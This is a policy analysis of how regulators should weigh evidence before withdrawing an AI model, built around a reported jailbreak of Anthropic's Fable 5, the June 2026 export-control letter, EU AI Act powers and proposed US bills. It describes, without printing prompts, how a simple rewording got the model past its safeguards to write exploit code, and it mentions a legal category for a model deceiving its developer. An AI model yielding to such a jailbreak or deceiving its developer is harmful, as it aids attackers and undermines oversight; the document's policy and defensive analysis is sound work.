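Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies being judged will lack credibility, as a software company's ratings of its own flaws would. The article suggests moving the work to an independent body, preferably OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance and already has a draft system for scoring AI vulnerabilities. The article's author, who discloses the connection, is a founding member of the scoring project. Its other founding members include representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, along with people from the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

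Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell AI models or access to them, so they share an interest in a scale on which most jailbreaks count as minor. Measuring capability gain against other available models also suits them as a group, because each company's progress lowers everyone's severity scores. Their interests still differ in some ways. Microsoft and Google compete with Anthropic and have no reason to help it play down its jailbreaks, and Amazon's own researchers reported the one that started the dispute.

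Some of Anthropic's rules work against its interests, though. A developer cannot argue for a lower severity level once the points have been assigned, and an assessor can raise the level for reasons outside the company's control. A company's own scale can also become evidence against it. ARC's engineers had rated inflator ruptures ten out of ten for severity, and NHTSA used that rating against the company when it refused a recall. An AI developer that has published its definition of a critical jailbreak would find it hard to claim later that a jailbreak meeting that definition is harmless.

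Who scores a jailbreak probably matters more than who wrote the scale. Anthropic reviews the Fable 5 jailbreaks that researchers submit through HackerOne. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA do the scoring instead. They would receive reports, reproduce the attack and variations on it, and test other companies' models before rating the severity. Those tests would supply most of what an assessor needs to score capability gain. The NSA is not neutral either, since it had reportedly pressed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. CAISI would be a better choice to run the tests, and the developer should be entitled to see the scores and respond to them.

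### Deciding what to investigate

NHTSA also rates severity. Its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) sets out matrices that combine how badly a possible defect could hurt people with how often it occurs. Staff use these matrices to decide whether to investigate, not whether to demand a recall.

A matrix lets a regulator treat two problems differently even when their points would add up to the same total. If NHTSA added a severity score out of ten to a frequency score out of ten, an inflator that very rarely explodes (10 + 1) and an interior light that often fails (1 + 10) might both get 11. With a matrix, the agency can decide what to do about each combination of severity and frequency, so it can investigate the inflator and ignore the light. A jailbreak matrix could put capability gain on one axis and ease of access on the other, and require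 an immediate investigation of any jailbreak with the highest capability gain, even if only one team knew how to do it.

NHTSA's frequency ratings also draw on failures that have already happened to drivers, whereas ratings of a jailbreak's ease of weaponization and discoverability are forecasts of how many attackers will use it. Officials need forecasts, but forecasts are weaker evidence than counts of actual incidents.

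There is a case for giving a jailbreak score more power than NHTSA gives its matrices. If every CJS-4 jailbreak led automatically to withdrawal, developers would know the rule in advance, and officials would not have to improvise at short notice. Withdrawal would also be faster, and speed matters more for a leaked hacking technique than for a steering part that fails a few times a year.

Experience with CVSS suggests that using severity scores to decide when to withdraw a model would go badly. For years, the US government based federal agencies' deadlines for fixing software flaws mainly on CVSS scores. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by score alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced the score-based deadlines with a decision framework that also considers factors such as whether attackers are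 already using a flaw. Wrong CVSS scores mostly led to wasted work, but a wrong score that triggered a model's withdrawal would cut off millions of users.

Another reason to limit the role of the severity grade is that assessors may raise a level but never lower it. This rule makes sense for choosing what to investigate, because an unnecessary investigation takes a few days of testing, while a missed jailbreak could do much more harm. When the decision is whether to withdraw a model, mistakes in either direction are serious, and a rule that corrects only grades that are too low will produce too many withdrawals. If withdrawal depended on the grade, developers would also have a strong reason to dispute each point and would become less willing to report jailbreaks.

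CNAS wants the response to grow with the assessed risk, from patching one jailbreak to checking users' identities and finally cutting off public access. But it accepts that a standing assessment "would not make decisions for the government". A score could still have automatic consequences short of withdrawal, such as setting deadlines for the developer to hand over its records and for CAISI to rerun the attack. In June, a provisional CJS-3 would have been a good reason for CAISI to start testing on the Thursday night, first checking whether GPT-5.5 could produce the same results.

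## What proof do the powers to withdraw a model require?

However severe officials judge a jailbreak to be, they need a legal power to withdraw the model, and each power has its own rules about evidence. In June 2026 the United States had no power designed for withdrawing AI models. On 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that let developers voluntarily give the government early access to new models but gave nobody the power to stop or end a release. According to the law firm Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), the order expressly rejected mandatory licensing or approval before release.

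Officials used export-control law instead, which Congress wrote mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign adversaries.

### What the June letter had to show

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls. It can use an "is informed" letter to notify a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export, according to Harvard Law Review. Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic four days later.

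According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, the letter had two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

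The government can meet the "unacceptable risk" test easily. The regulation does not set a probability of diversion or require BIS to show the company any evidence. BIS can give notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. Neither legal ground mentions safeguards, so officials did not have to show that the jailbreak worked or that it gave attackers anything new.

One provision of the 2018 Act could have helped Anthropic. It requires agencies, when they identify an emerging technology to control, to consider how far other countries have developed it and whether export controls would limit its spread. This resembles the comparison with other available models that Anthropic wanted officials to make. It is unclear whether officials followed the Act's process for Fable 5.

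The letter also put the burden on Anthropic, which had to apply for the licence and faced civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026). The requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it. Lutnick eventually ended it with another letter, stating that a licence was "no longer required", as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

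Withholding the evidence may have led to a worse decision. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, cites a New York Times report that some officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. If that is right, showing Anthropic the document and giving it a few hours to respond might have exposed the problem before the order went out.

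Anthropic could have appealed, but probably not to anyone independent. Export regulations let a company appeal to the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, who was then Jeffrey Kessler. His superior had signed the order, and he later defended it before Congress. The 2018 Act also exempts Commerce's decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies. A challenger can still argue in court that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but a judge would not normally weigh the evidence behind the decision.

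Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had used Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the letter, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

The main question in such a case would have been whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS lacked it. Commerce might have replied that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unpersuasive, because BIS has said that potential access to a technology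 is not a release of it.

A judge could have settled all of this without reading Amazon's report. Whether Anthropic's side won might not have depended on how dangerous the jailbreak was.

### Why a rule about foreign nationals shut out Americans

Export-control law can restrict a foreigner's access to American technology, even inside the United States, but it gives the government no obvious way to stop an American from using an American product at home. Christakis compares the June order with the 1990s restrictions on exporting strong encryption, which left Americans free to use it. He thinks officials wanted the models taken down for everyone and used the strongest tool immediately available. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, a rule that legally covered only foreigners was enough to do that.

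The other federal powers would have been harder to use. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of many US sanctions, requires the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. It also exempts "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct companies to fill defence orders, but is poorly suited to stopping them from offering a product. No US agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against unsafe products.

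A user's nationality is also a poor guide to whether they are dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to tell its users' nationalities, the letter would have barred a French engineer protecting a hospital's network and left an American criminal with full access.

Since June, the administration seems to have gained considerable informal control over releases. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the voluntary framework amounts to "a de facto licensing regime". Such informal pressure requires no proof and leaves a court little to review. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, asked the administration in August which legal powers it would use to restrict models, whether these would include export controls on foreign nationals inside the country, and which officials would decide.

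### What the European Union can do

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers meant for this situation. The Commission could not have used them in June, because its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks) began on 2 August 2026. It does not appear to have used them to withdraw a model since.

Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when a developer's documents are not enough to show whether the developer is complying with the Act, or when the office wants to investigate a "systemic risk" from one of the most capable models. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts. It could therefore rerun a reported jailbreak with and without the developer's safeguards.

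A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an evaluation by sending the AI Office a formal alert. The panel needs only a reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, but it must describe the facts and give its reasons. If the Act's powers had been in force, somebody with a jailbreak like Amazon's could have taken it to the panel. To send an alert, the panel would have had to explain in writing why the jailbreak was worrying.

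Under Article 93, the Commission may then ask a developer to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For this harsher step, the article sets no evidentiary threshold and requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". EU courts would probably demand more, because EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate.

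The Act's definition of systemic risk provides some protection, because the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A jailbreak that obtained only what a much weaker model could produce would be hard to fit within this definition. If Anthropic's retest was right, Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit code as Fable 5, so Amazon's demonstration alone would not have established a systemic risk.

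The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond, although it can act first in an emergency. The developer can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Under Article 93 the Commission makes requests, but a developer that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

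Members of the US Congress have proposed replacing the improvised use of export controls with a power designed for AI, but none of the proposals had become law by early December 2026. The most detailed is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with four other sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The wording discussed here comes from the July bill.

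That bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For a jailbreak, the relevant incident is the model helping somebody develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon by providing "assistance that is not publicly available".

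This requirement is less strict than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the disaster itself need not be imminent. If a jailbroken model could foreseeably help somebody carry out an attack next year that does a billion dollars of damage, the secretary could argue that the risk is already present.

The bill also sets a baseline for capability uplift. It excludes risks from information that anyone can get in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model", where a foundation model is a general-purpose AI model. A developer could therefore cite search results and public databases in its favour, but not another company's chatbot. Under this exclusion, Anthropic could have pointed out that some of the flaws in Amazon's test were already on public lists, but its strongest evidence, that eight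 other models wrote the same exploit code, would not have helped. Anthropic might still have argued that help from a rival's public chatbot is "publicly available" assistance, a question the bill leaves open.

If the secretary ignored rival models when judging a release, developers couldn't justify each new model by pointing to the ones already available. But the secretary could then also withdraw a model that attackers could easily replace with a rival.

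The secretary could act in two stages. To issue a provisional order, the secretary would need only a "preliminary determination" of an imminent catastrophic risk, not a technical assessment. The secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent, and would have to justify the exception in writing. The order would have to describe the source of the risk "with reasonable particularity" and state what would lead the secretary to lift it. Anthropic says the June letter gave no specific details.

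A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days after receiving it to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the developer would see all the information behind the order, and the secretary would have to show "that adequate evidence supports the order".

The bill does not define "adequate evidence." The rules for suspending government contractors use the same phrase to mean enough information to support a reasonable belief. If the secretary or a court adopted that meaning, the government would need less proof than in a recall case. The secretary who issued the order, or a hearing officer chosen by the secretary, would judge the evidence.

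To keep the model offline for longer, the secretary would need to make a written finding stating its factual basis. This final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding on the current facts. The bill also allows orders narrower than a shutdown, which apply only to certain users, uses or safeguards. In June, for example, the secretary could have suspended Fable 5's work on code but left it online for ordinary writing, if Anthropic could separate the two.

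Judges would have a smaller role than in recall cases, which they decide afresh. Until the secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. An order like June's, which the government lifted after 18 days, could easily end before then without a judge reviewing it. A court could overturn a final order if it was "arbitrary" or "capricious", which generally means that the secretary had no reasonable basis for it.

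The July bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That rule might not have prevented the June letter, which was about diversion to foreign military users. Anthropic could have argued that Sacks had publicly explained the restrictions as a response to the jailbreak, and that the rule covers any action based "in substantial part" on such a risk. A secretary who wanted to keep using export controls would probably avoid mentioning jailbreaks.

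### Licences, safety standards and judges

Three other proposals would divide the burden of proof differently. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the two newest with the revised FRONTIER Act. The three bills it compares would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. Under a licence requirement, the developer normally has to convince the regulator that its safeguards are good enough, so a jailbreak found before release could delay approval even if nobody had proved it dangerous. A jailbreak found after release is a harder case, because the regulator would already have approved a model that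 probably had undiscovered jailbreaks and would need to explain why this one made a difference.

The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government safety standards before release, including internal release. Such standards could simplify a dispute over a jailbreak, as written safety standards do for cars. If a standard specified how long a model's cybersecurity safeguards had to withstand a certain kind of attack, testers could measure whether the model passed. The standard's strictness would matter a great deal, since almost no model could meet one that allowed no jailbreaks.

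Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. For more than a year, the secretary could therefore stop a model without any standards to judge it by.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, which would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's conclusions. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator.

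Of all the proposals, this one is closest to a contested vehicle recall, because a judge would examine the evidence independently and the government would have to prove its case. It would have given Anthropic what it complained of lacking in June. But judges have little expertise in AI, and refusing to defer to evaluators who have spent months testing a model could waste the best evidence available. A manufacturer can usually keep selling a suspect car while its case goes through the courts, and a similar delay in withdrawing a model would be a serious weakness if a jailbreak was already helping attackers. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so a court-based system could be fast if the law let them act on incomplete evidence.

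The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge could presumably take that harm into account when deciding whether there was a catastrophic risk, but the draft would still give extra weight to the harm from blocking the model. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would rewrite the part overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

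### Do developers have to report jailbreaks?

California and New York have passed laws for AI that resemble car manufacturers' duty to report safety defects, but they cover few jailbreaks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An incident qualifies if someone obtains a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and people are hurt as a result, a catastrophic risk causes harm, a developer loses control of a model and people are hurt, or a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

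Amazon's jailbreak does not fit any of these, so Anthropic would not have had to report it. Even when an incident qualifies, the developer has to provide only the date, a short description, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. A regulator could not estimate a success rate or capability uplift from those details.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to JD Supra's *March 2026* (2026). It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. That deadline will produce reports faster, but the Act's final version follows California's law closely, so it probably won't produce many more reports about jailbreaks.

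The July FRONTIER Act would also set a 72-hour deadline, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Its list of four incidents is similar, but three of them, including theft of model weights, would have to be reported even if nobody had been hurt. A successful jailbreak would still not have to be reported until it had caused a catastrophe.

The bill would fill part of this gap in two other ways. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their models as well as incidents. The largest would also have to hire independent evaluators with access to their unredacted records. An evaluator who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. Both routes would produce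 better evidence than a phone call from another company's chief executive. But both depend on somebody first deciding that a jailbreak is extremely dangerous, so a regulator would not hear about the many weaker ones that would help it judge whether a new jailbreak was unusual.

The July bill might even have prevented states from collecting that information. It would bar them from requiring developers to report safety incidents, such as a "material failure of a safety mitigation." That phrase describes a serious jailbreak well, but the bill's own definition of an incident that developers must report does not include it. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act would not override stronger state laws, so a state could presumably require jailbreak reports.

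### Who has to prove what

The table compares the powers now in force with the main proposals. A dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues do not cover.

| Power | Who decides | Trigger and test | Who has to prove it | Is the developer heard first? | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle recall | NHTSA, or a judge if the manufacturer refuses | A defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety | The government: more likely than not | Yes | A judge hears the evidence afresh |
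| "Is informed" letter | Commerce Department | An "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence | Nobody in advance; the company must then obtain a licence | Not required | Very limited |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | The Commission | Normally, for at least ten working days | EU courts |
| FRONTIER Act (July), provisional order | Commerce secretary | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | The secretary, with "adequate evidence", at a hearing after the order | Yes, unless it is too urgent | Constitutional claims only, until there is a final order |
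| FRONTIER Act (July), final order | Commerce secretary | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The secretary | Yes, if it asks for a hearing in time | A judge checks whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce regulator | Approval required before release | Presumably the developer | – | – |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce secretary | A model fails government standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | – | – | – |
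| Anthropic's bill | Federal court | An imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Department | Presumably, in court | The court makes the decision itself |

The power the government used in June required the least proof. It also had the widest effect in practice, since a single letter removed two models worldwide. Under vehicle law, the government needs far stronger evidence to force a manufacturer to offer free repairs.

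Putting the burden of proof on the government does not ensure that its evidence is good. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a secretary could meet the burden at a hearing with Amazon's report and an expert who found it alarming, if the hearing officer accepted them as adequate. Anthropic could see the report and answer it, which would be a considerable improvement on June. But the hearing officer would have no rule for weighing the report's lack of a success rate, or the fact that the researchers had planted some of the flaws.

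None of the current laws sets out what a jailbreak report must contain. The EU's scientific panel has to give facts and reasons, and a Californian developer has to describe an incident briefly, but neither has to state how many attempts failed, what other tools could do, or whether anyone has repeated the test.

One clause of the July FRONTIER Act could fill this gap. If the secretary has published methods for assessing catastrophic risk, a technical assessment must apply them to the model before the secretary can make the finding needed for a final order. CAISI could write a method for jailbreaks that required independent reruns, a full count of attempts and a comparison with other available tools. Once the secretary published it, the government would have to follow it before keeping a model offline beyond the provisional period. But the clause as drafted gives the secretary a reason not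 to publish any methods, because without them the department would not have to prepare an assessment.

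## How sure should a regulator be before acting?

Even with good test results, officials would have to decide how sure they need to be that a jailbreak is dangerous. They could err by leaving a dangerous model online or by taking a reasonably safe one away from everybody who uses it. The less harm a withdrawal would do and the more it would prevent, the less certain they need to be.

### A rule for weighing the two mistakes

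Let *p* be the probability that a jailbreak is as serious as somebody alleges. If it is, let *H* be the harm that attackers would do before the developer patches it, and *r* the share of that harm that withdrawing the model would prevent. Let *C* be the cost of withdrawal to everyone, including the users who lose the model. Withdrawal prevents *p* × *H* × *r* of harm on average, and it costs *C* whether the claim turns out to be true or false. It is therefore worthwhile if:

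*p* > *C* / (*H* × *r*)

The figures in this section's calculations are invented. If *C* is 200, *H* is 2,000 and *r* is 0.5, the threshold is 200 / 1,000, or 0.2. A regulator should then withdraw the model if the claim has more than a 20% chance of being true. That is well below the "more likely than not" standard the government must meet in a contested vehicle recall.

Now suppose that attackers could get almost the same help from other models, so that withdrawal would prevent only a twentieth of the harm. With *r* at 0.05, the threshold is 200 / 100, or 2. A probability cannot be higher than 1, so withdrawal is not justified even if everyone agrees that the jailbreak is real and severe. The decision therefore depends heavily on how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers already have.

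Officials have to estimate *p* for the whole allegation. Hardly anyone disputed in June that Amazon's prompts got answers from Fable 5. David Sacks made the more serious allegation that the technique gave access to the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. An official could have been 95% sure that the prompts worked and only 10% sure that they gave this access.

The rule is crude, because jailbreaks vary in severity and nobody can estimate *H* well. If *H* might be anything from 200 to 20,000, the threshold in the first example ranges from 2 to 0.02. But two officials who disagree about a withdrawal can still use the rule to find out whether they disagree about the jailbreak, the harm or the cost.

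### How jailbreaks differ from vehicle defects

Attackers look for jailbreaks on purpose, and one of them can post a working prompt that thousands of people copy within hours. Nobody could make the failure rate of ARC's inflators jump overnight like that. The speed and scale of copying make *H* larger and the harm come sooner, so a regulator should act on a lower probability than it would for a car. How much lower depends on who has the technique. A prompt on a public forum is more urgent than one in a confidential report, although other people could easily have found a rewording as simple as Amazon's.

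A regulator may also have to act before there is any record of injuries. General Motors' wheels had been breaking for years when the government sued, but the first known victim of a jailbreak could be a hospital that has already lost its patients' records. The regulator therefore has to use tests as evidence instead of injuries. The threshold stays the same, because the regulator can require the same probability and establish it by experiment.

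Sound evidence of actual misuse would still raise *p* sharply. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Fable 5* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Semafor could not find out what the suspicion was based on. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, cites later reporting by The Verge that the suspicion came from confusion with a brief incident some weeks earlier.

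A few hundred collapsed wheels are informative because most trucks do not have wheels that collapse, whereas every AI model has jailbreaks, most of them minor. Learning that somebody has found a jailbreak should therefore barely change a regulator's estimate of how likely it is to be severe, and the report needs further evidence to reach any given threshold. Attackers can also jailbreak another model if the regulator withdraws this one, which lowers *r* and raises the threshold.

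An AI developer can put a new classifier in front of every user at once, whereas many owners never bring a recalled car in for repair. A fast patch leaves attackers less time, but it also makes the withdrawal shorter and less disruptive, so its effect on the threshold isn't obvious. Suppose a shutdown causes 40 units of harm through immediate disruption and another 10 a day, while attackers would do 100 units a day, half of which the shutdown would prevent. If the patch takes 20 days, the threshold is 240 / 1,000, or 24%. If it takes two days, the threshold is 60 / 100, or 60%. A fast patch raises the threshold because the immediate disruption is just as large, but the shutdown prevents only two days of harm.

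Withdrawing a cybersecurity model also takes it away from defenders, a loss with no close equivalent when a driver leaves a faulty car at home. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security firm Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that such restrictions create "a massive imbalance at the worst possible time" because they bind defenders but not attackers (*100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*). Mowshowitz writes that the order also shut out UK AISI, one of the main bodies testing Anthropic's safeguards. These losses raise *C* and therefore the threshold.

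Crellin (2026) reports in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* that more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a letter in August 2026 warning that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". They expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more common within months. If they were right, attackers gain a lot from a severe jailbreak while most systems are still unrepaired, though defenders also lose a lot when a good model goes offline.

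A regulator can withdraw a model only while the developer controls it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the weights of a model like Fable 5 never leave Anthropic's servers, so the company can switch it off for everyone. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people keep their copies whatever the regulator orders, so *r* is close to zero and the threshold cannot be met. A regulator with doubts about an open-weight model should therefore act on weaker evidence before the weights are published, because it cannot withdraw the model afterwards.

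Open-weight models also affect decisions about hosted ones. In *Fable 5 is back* (2026), the security training company Immersive Labs argues that removing one company's hosted model only shifts demand to open-weight models, which anyone can download. This argument applies only to abilities that open-weight models already have.

### Withdraw now, or test for two days?

The rule compares withdrawal with doing nothing, but officials can also test the claim before they decide. Suppose a patch will take 20 days, and the figures from the first example are spread evenly over that time. If the claim is true, attackers would do 100 of harm a day. Withdrawal would cost 10 a day and prevent half of that harm. Suppose also that two days of testing would settle whether the claim is true.

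The regulator has three options. It can withdraw the model for the full 20 days without testing. It can test for two days with the model online, and withdraw it for the other 18 only if the test confirms the claim. Or it can suspend the model during the test and restore it if the test doesn't confirm the claim. The table gives the average net benefit of each option, meaning the harm prevented minus the cost of withdrawal.

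| Chance that the claim is true | Withdraw without testing | Test first, then decide | Suspend during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −100 | 72 | 62 |
| 30% | 100 | 216 | 226 |
| 60% | 400 | 432 | 472 |

Withdrawing the model without a test is the worst option in every row. A test lets the regulator restore a model that turns out to be safe, so withdrawing without one makes sense only if officials are already certain or cannot run a useful test. The other two options are close. Suspending the model during the test is better once *p* is above 20%. This is the same threshold as before because the regulator is applying the same rule, but to two days of harm and two days of cost.

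The timing of the harm and the cost can change that threshold a lot. If half of all the harm would come in the first two days, because attackers are already sharing the prompt, the regulator should suspend the model at any probability above 4%. If the harm is spread evenly but the shutdown brings an immediate disruption cost of 40, the threshold rises to about 43%. Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users and few people had seen Amazon's report, so the second case seems closer to the situation on 12 June. Two days of testing that started on the Thursday night would have ended on Saturday.

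Real tests make mistakes, so one positive result may not be enough. Imagine 1,000 alarming reports, of which 50 are as serious as alleged. A test that confirms 90% of the serious reports and wrongly confirms 10% of the rest will confirm 45 serious reports and 95 others. After one positive result, a regulator should therefore put the probability that a report is as serious as alleged at 45 / 140, or about 32%. That exceeds the 20% threshold in the example but not the 43% one. A second positive result from an independent test with the same accuracy would raise the probability to about 81%. A negative first result would have lowered it to about 0.6%.

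Mowshowitz proposed a test for June that would have addressed the serious allegation. Testers would take real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who did not know where the flaw was would attack the software using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, and others would try with the weaker models. If the Fable 5 group did no better, officials would have had good reason to leave Fable 5 online.

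### Where each side would set the threshold

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's analysis from Centre Law Group, concludes that the government and Anthropic both accepted a power to restrict dangerous AI in the June dispute, but differed over the threshold and the process. In an essay published a few days before the order and quoted by Rozenshtein, Dario Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model found "in light of third-party assessment, to present unacceptable risks".

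The administration was prepared to act on a credible warning about a very capable model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to describe as anything but serious, and he pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. In the rule's terms, officials thought *H* was so large that *p* could be small. But the harm from a cyberweapon counts only if the jailbreak releases one, and the public had no way to check that. *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic* reports that a White House spokesperson said the jailbreak "was very serious" and that the details were classified. Secret evidence can be good, but someone outside the dispute has to be allowed to examine it.

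One official gave Axios a different reason, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This is a coherent argument for a short delay, since the same attack does less damage to a better-defended system. But it would have applied even if nobody had jailbroken Fable 5, and it would still have applied after the jailbreak was patched.

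The White House reportedly went further during the negotiations and wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. The evidence for this is thin. *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, a Gadget Review article by Myle, describes a demand for zero jailbreaks, but Axios, as quoted by Mowshowitz, calls making the models impossible to jailbreak "one option". The Axios wording sounds more like an idea in a negotiation than a formal condition. It would be unworkable as a standard because every model fails it. A regulator could withdraw any model at any time without considering how much harm the jailbreak could do.

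A milder version would require developers to block every bypass they know about. They could meet that standard, but their models would refuse more legitimate requests, and attackers could still use bypasses that nobody had reported.

Anthropic objected on the night of the shutdown that a standard of recalling models over a narrow potential jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. That is true of a rule covering every model, but less clearly true of what the administration was doing. Officials said they were worried only about models at or above Mythos's level, which in June meant one company's products. The objection has become stronger since, because other developers have released more capable models that also have jailbreaks.

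Anthropic has been less specific about when it would accept a withdrawal. In its June plan for grading jailbreaks, it promised to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" immediately for the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. It did not say whether these mitigations would include taking the model offline. A regulator could hardly leave that choice to the developer during such an attack.

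The security experts who wrote to the government thought it had acted "without any real risk to justify it", and they made recommendations for future cases. Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026) lists four: consult industry and academics, make rules through a democratic process, enforce them openly with "appropriate time given to remediate", and restrict models only to the "minimal extent necessary". The last follows from the decision rule, since a narrower restriction does less harm. Allowing time to remediate is reasonable for a confidential report about a borderline behaviour, but not for a prompt that criminals are already using.

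CNAS suggested graded responses, from a patch to a complete cut-off as the assessed risk rises, rather than a single threshold. It also suggested protecting the likely targets. If a jailbreak helps people attack a certain kind of system, the government can help operators repair those systems, which reduces the harm from every model.

### The case for precaution

Critics of the order often pointed out that Amazon's examples were trivial. Mowshowitz, himself one of those critics, also gave the best answer to this objection. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats only two flowers, the keeper should still worry about the open cage. Amazon's results showed that a rewording could get past the safeguards, but not what a hostile expert might get the same way.

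The argument is stronger when the possible harm is very large. If *H* were 50,000 in the earlier example, the threshold would fall to 0.8%, and few officials could have been 99.2% sure on 12 June that the technique led to nothing worse. The government can also correct a needless withdrawal more easily than a failure to withdraw a dangerous model. Fable 5 came back after 19 days, but nobody can recover stolen data or make attackers forget a flaw in a power company's software. The people best placed to judge the danger worked for Anthropic, which would lose money if officials took the model down, so officials might have waited a long time for the company to agree.

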